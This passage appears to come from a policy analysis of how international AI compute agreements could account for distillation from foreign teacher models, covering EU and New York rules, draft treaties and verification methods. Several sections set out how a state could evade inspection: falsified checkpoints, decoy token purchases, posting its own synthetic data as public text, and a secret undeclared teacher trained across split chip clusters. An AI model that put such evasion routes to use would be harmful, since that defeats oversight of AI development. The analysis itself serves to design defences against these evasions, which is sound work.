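The state in the first section used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and has a capability gap of 5. Suppose an agreement sets a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the state's developers collected 400 billion tokens from a foreign teacher with 100 billion active parameters. The provider used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train that teacher, which will generate 10¹⁵ tokens for all its customers before the provider retires it. The state's total depends on what the declaration includes.

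| What the declaration counts | Total FLOP | Within the limit? | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes | 5.0 |
| Also the compute that generated the teacher's outputs | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | Yes | 4.9 |
| Also a share of the teacher's training, in proportion to use | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | Yes | 4.9 |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | No | 0.4 |

The compute used to generate the outputs adds only 2 per cent, as in the earlier estimate for R1. The proportional share adds even less, because the state received 0.04 per cent of the teacher's tokens.

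Adding all of the teacher's training compute to the state's total puts the state far over the limit, although it used less than half the permitted compute. It also closes the gap, so the state could use another 10²⁵ FLOP in secret without its model looking unexpectedly capable. If ten states learned from the same teacher, their combined total would include that teacher's training ten times.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose adjusting the total instead. They worry that a developer could use distillation to match the capability of a model above a legal threshold while staying below it, and they recommend that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold. That would raise the state's total to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A multiplier that high makes sense for a regulator that wants to examine dangerous models early, but it is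 too high for judging whether a declaration is honest, because distillation probably reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.5 to 5 when capability is measured on a broad index. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure compute savings.

The simplest solution is to apply the limit to the state's own operations and use the list of teachers to explain the gap. For each teacher, the list should give the version, dates, means of access and number of tokens. Tokens are a better unit than FLOP here because customers of a closed model rarely know its size.

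### The European and New York rules

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, and developers of such models have extra duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should count the compute used to generate any synthetic training data that isn't public. If it generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it should count the compute for all 100. It may leave out the compute used to generate public synthetic data and, in distillation, the compute used to train the parent model. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

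The European rule therefore matches the second row of the table. But the European Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent of the reported figure, so the 2 per cent for a teacher's outputs would fall within the margin of error. The rule also doesn't specify who must have generated the data. A developer that bought private replies from a foreign provider would apparently have to count the provider's operations, although it could only guess how many there were.

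New York's legislature first tried to cover distillation directly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. The definition also included any model made by knowledge distillation from such a model, if the student's final training run cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for V3 would have been just above that minimum.

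The definition of knowledge distillation covered only supervised learning from a larger model that produced a smaller one with similar capabilities. It missed cases where the student is bigger than its teacher, as a model as large as Kimi K3 might be, and methods that use the teacher to reward the student in reinforcement learning.

New York's RAISE Act no longer covers distilled models as a separate category. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027. A summary by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), confirms that the amendment removed both the distillation clause and the cost threshold. In its final form, the New York State Senate's *RAISE Act* applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations,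 including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. R1 would fall below that threshold by a factor of 25, whether or not it was distilled from another model.

Under both laws, a developer that downloads a model's weights and trains them further has to count the original training, but one that trains a new model on the original model's outputs does not have to count it.

### What the verification proposals leave out

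Even leaving distillation aside, researchers who design international agreements haven't settled how to count compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that there is no standard way to measure it. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review of proposals, notes disagreement over whether thresholds should cover only pretraining or also later training and use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four would make training illegal above a limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP across the proposals. The other four concentrate on verification and leave the limit unspecified.

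*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on pretraining compute as a stand-in for broader safety rules. Such a limit would miss most distillation from closed models, because it happens after pretraining. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors confirm that a state's declared uses of large-scale AI compute follow the rules and that it has no undeclared ones. A state that bought a foreign model's outputs could pass both checks, because that model ran on someone else's chips.

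The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²². It would also ban further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that already existed when it took effect. It defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so generating a teacher model's outputs doesn't count. Neither the definitions nor the article on training contains a rule for a teacher's compute or outputs.

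A state could do a lot of distillation without having to report it. For example, a run of 10²² FLOP would be enough to train R1, whose weights are already public, on 45 billion tokens of a teacher's text. That is about ten passes through the dataset that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models.

Above 10²² FLOP, the draft is much stricter. States would have to submit a compute estimate, give inspectors supervised access to all training code and data, and use only approved techniques. Scher and colleagues include data generation among the methods used to build frontier models, so the agreement's technical body could presumably approve or forbid distillation, but they don't say which it should do.

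### Evidence a state could offer

The most useful evidence is a record of where the training data came from. For every synthetic example, a developer could keep the prompt, the full reply, the date, and the teacher model's name and version. Before training starts, it could give inspectors a hash of these records, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. From the records, inspectors could see how much teacher text the developer used and in which subjects. They would also see how it chose its data, which competitors would want to copy, and possibly proof that it broke a provider's terms.

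A dishonest developer could put the wrong teacher's name on the text. The provider of the named teacher could check this by running the same version of the model on the same prompts and calculating

d = average of [−log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − H(qₜ)]

over all the tokens. The first term is the teacher's loss on the token that appears in the text. The second, its entropy, is the average loss it would have on tokens it chose itself. For example, if it gives three words probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 per cent, the entropy is 0.75. For text the teacher really wrote, d should be close to zero, while another model's text will usually give a higher value. The provider needs to know the original settings and any hidden instructions or reasoning, and must still have the old version.

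Checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, can show when a model became more capable. Suppose a model scores 134 on the ECI just before training on a teacher's outputs and 140 just after. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points, that gain is equivalent to using 5.6 times as much compute. The teacher's contribution is probably smaller, because the developer's own examples would also have raised the score. A high score before that training would point to another cause.

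A state can falsify a series of training checkpoints by starting it with a model it had already trained in secret, so inspectors should ask for checkpoints going back to the initial random weights. Anyone who copies the checkpoints also gets the entire model. That matters less for DeepSeek or Moonshot, which publish their final weights, than for a company that keeps its models closed.

Logs of purchased access, such as invoices, account names and request numbers, show when a developer obtained a teacher's outputs and how many, but not whether it trained on them. A state with hidden compute could buy a few billion tokens as a decoy and never train on them. An honest state also has good reason to hide these logs, because they could expose its companies to sanctions. To get honest answers, an agreement would have to restrict the use of such declarations in trade disputes.

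The best check on all of these records is to repeat part of the training. Inspectors pick two neighbouring checkpoints, run the declared code on the declared data starting from the first, and see whether they get the second. They have to allow some tolerance because different chips round numbers slightly differently. If a developer saved 1,000 checkpoints and falsified ten of the steps between them, repeating 100 randomly chosen steps would have a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one false step. For R1 this would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the original training.

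Repeating the fine-tuning stage takes much less computation. Three passes through DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens of distillation data, with a student of R1's size, take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek declared for V3 could do that in under an hour and a half. Inspectors could repeat the stage without the teacher's examples, which would come close to the direct test of how much the teacher contributed. To see whether the advantage lasted, they would also have to repeat the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reports about 41,000 chip-hours for R1's own training stage, which would take the same chips about 20 hours.

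A state that wants to exaggerate the teacher's contribution could train the version without a teacher on poor examples, so inspectors should choose the replacement data themselves. They would need to see the developer's code, data and weights, so the state would probably insist that they work at its facility.

### Providers' access records

An international process would need providers' access records to confirm an honest state's account. If a state says it got its training data from Claude, only Anthropic can confirm that Claude wrote the text. But Anthropic has no obligation to help a foreign government, and it might not want to help one it accuses of theft. An agreement would have to require providers to preserve their records and answer requests for confirmation.

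Model providers currently hold the records. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers, cloud companies and resellers share what they know, so that they can recognise distillation campaigns spread over several services. Sharing would improve the evidence but leave it under American control. An accused state would more readily trust a neutral body that held hashes of the records from the day the provider made them, while the provider kept the originals.

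The neutral body could then check a state's claims by sampling. Suppose the state declares 10 million exchanges, the body picks 1,000 at random, and the provider's logs contain all of them. The body can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of the declared exchanges are false. This works only if the state keeps the raw replies, because edited text no longer matches its original hash.

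The same three agencies also advise providers to subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers, so that the text is less useful for training. This could damage the evidence, because running the original model again might not reproduce what the customer received. The logs would therefore have to contain the replies as sent. Altered replies would also reduce the factor that an analyst could attribute to the teacher.

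An accused state could dispute who was behind the accounts, how many of a reseller's requests came from its companies, and whether anyone trained on the replies. It could also point out impossible dates, such as where the advisory lists GPT-5 as a teacher for R1 and V3. The European Commission already has a procedure for such disputes with AI companies. A developer that contests its model's classification receives a draft of any rejection, can respond before the decision, and can see its file, except for protected business secrets.

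Trade secrets are a problem for both sides, because access records contain other customers' conversations and could reveal how a provider detects extraction. Under the New York State Senate's final text, a developer may remove trade secrets from the safety documents it publishes if it describes and justifies what it removed and keeps the full version for five years. Scher and colleagues would let supervised inspectors examine sensitive training data, but would log everything they open and forbid them to take storage devices away. Both rules would also be suitable for access records.

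Deciding who may order an inspection is a political problem. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a council approves inspections of suspected violations. It starts with only the United States and China as members, and it decides by consensus. If an American company accused a Chinese laboratory, China could block the inspection, and the United States could then block a Chinese request to see the company's records.

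### Open weights, web text and resold logs

Open-weight teachers leave no access records, but their use is the easiest to verify because inspectors can download the same model and calculate whether it wrote the text. The state also has to run the teacher on its own or rented chips, so this should show up in its declared compute use. The same would apply to American companies. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a newspaper report that Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

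Chatbot text from the web is harder to trace. The European Commission excludes the compute behind public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. That is reasonable for text they collect by accident, but a state could exploit the exclusion by generating data with its own undeclared teacher, posting the data on an obscure website, and then collecting it as public text. An international agreement should exclude the compute only for text that the state and its companies didn't publish themselves.

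If a developer bought logs of other people's conversations, the provider can confirm that its model wrote the replies, but not that the developer received them. The state would need invoices or testimony from the seller to show that. The seller probably broke the provider's terms and may not have kept records, or may refuse to hand them over, so missing paperwork is weak evidence of hidden compute.

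### A state's own undeclared teacher

The hardest case is a state that uses hidden compute to train a large model, never releases it, and uses its outputs to train a smaller, declared one. The declaration misidentifies the teacher model but is otherwise true. The declared model really is distilled, its base model is ordinary, its checkpoints are genuine, and inspectors who repeat its training get the same result.

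Suppose a state used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a hidden teacher and 4 × 10²⁴ to train the student. If the state says the teacher was Claude and investigators believe it, they will attribute the student's unexpected capability to a foreign company's compute, even though the state trained both models. The state could make the claim more convincing by first training the hidden teacher on some of Claude's replies. The student would then pick up Claude's style, and perhaps its name, from the teacher.

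Sampling the declared exchanges is the best defence. If 90 per cent were genuine and the rest came from the secret teacher, a random check of 30 exchanges would find at least one false one 96 per cent of the time. The state could respond that it can't identify the source of some of its data. Honest developers will often have to say the same, so unidentified text should lead to further inspection rather than a verdict.

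That inspection has to look for chips. Training the teacher in 90 days would take about 22,000 H800s running at 30 per cent of their top speed. Scher and colleagues would require states to declare and monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and an H100 is about as fast as an H800. To stay within that limit, the state would have to split its chips into nearly 1,400 groups and find a way to train one model across them without fast connections between the groups.

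A secret teacher model is much harder to find if the state trained it before the agreement took effect. Using it to generate 400 billion tokens in 90 days would take only about 100 H800s, even at a tenth of their top speed. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives states 120 days to register their large groups of chips, and an agreement could require a similar register of existing models, including unreleased ones. A state that left its best model off the register would still have to explain any model-written text in its declared training data that no registered model could have produced.
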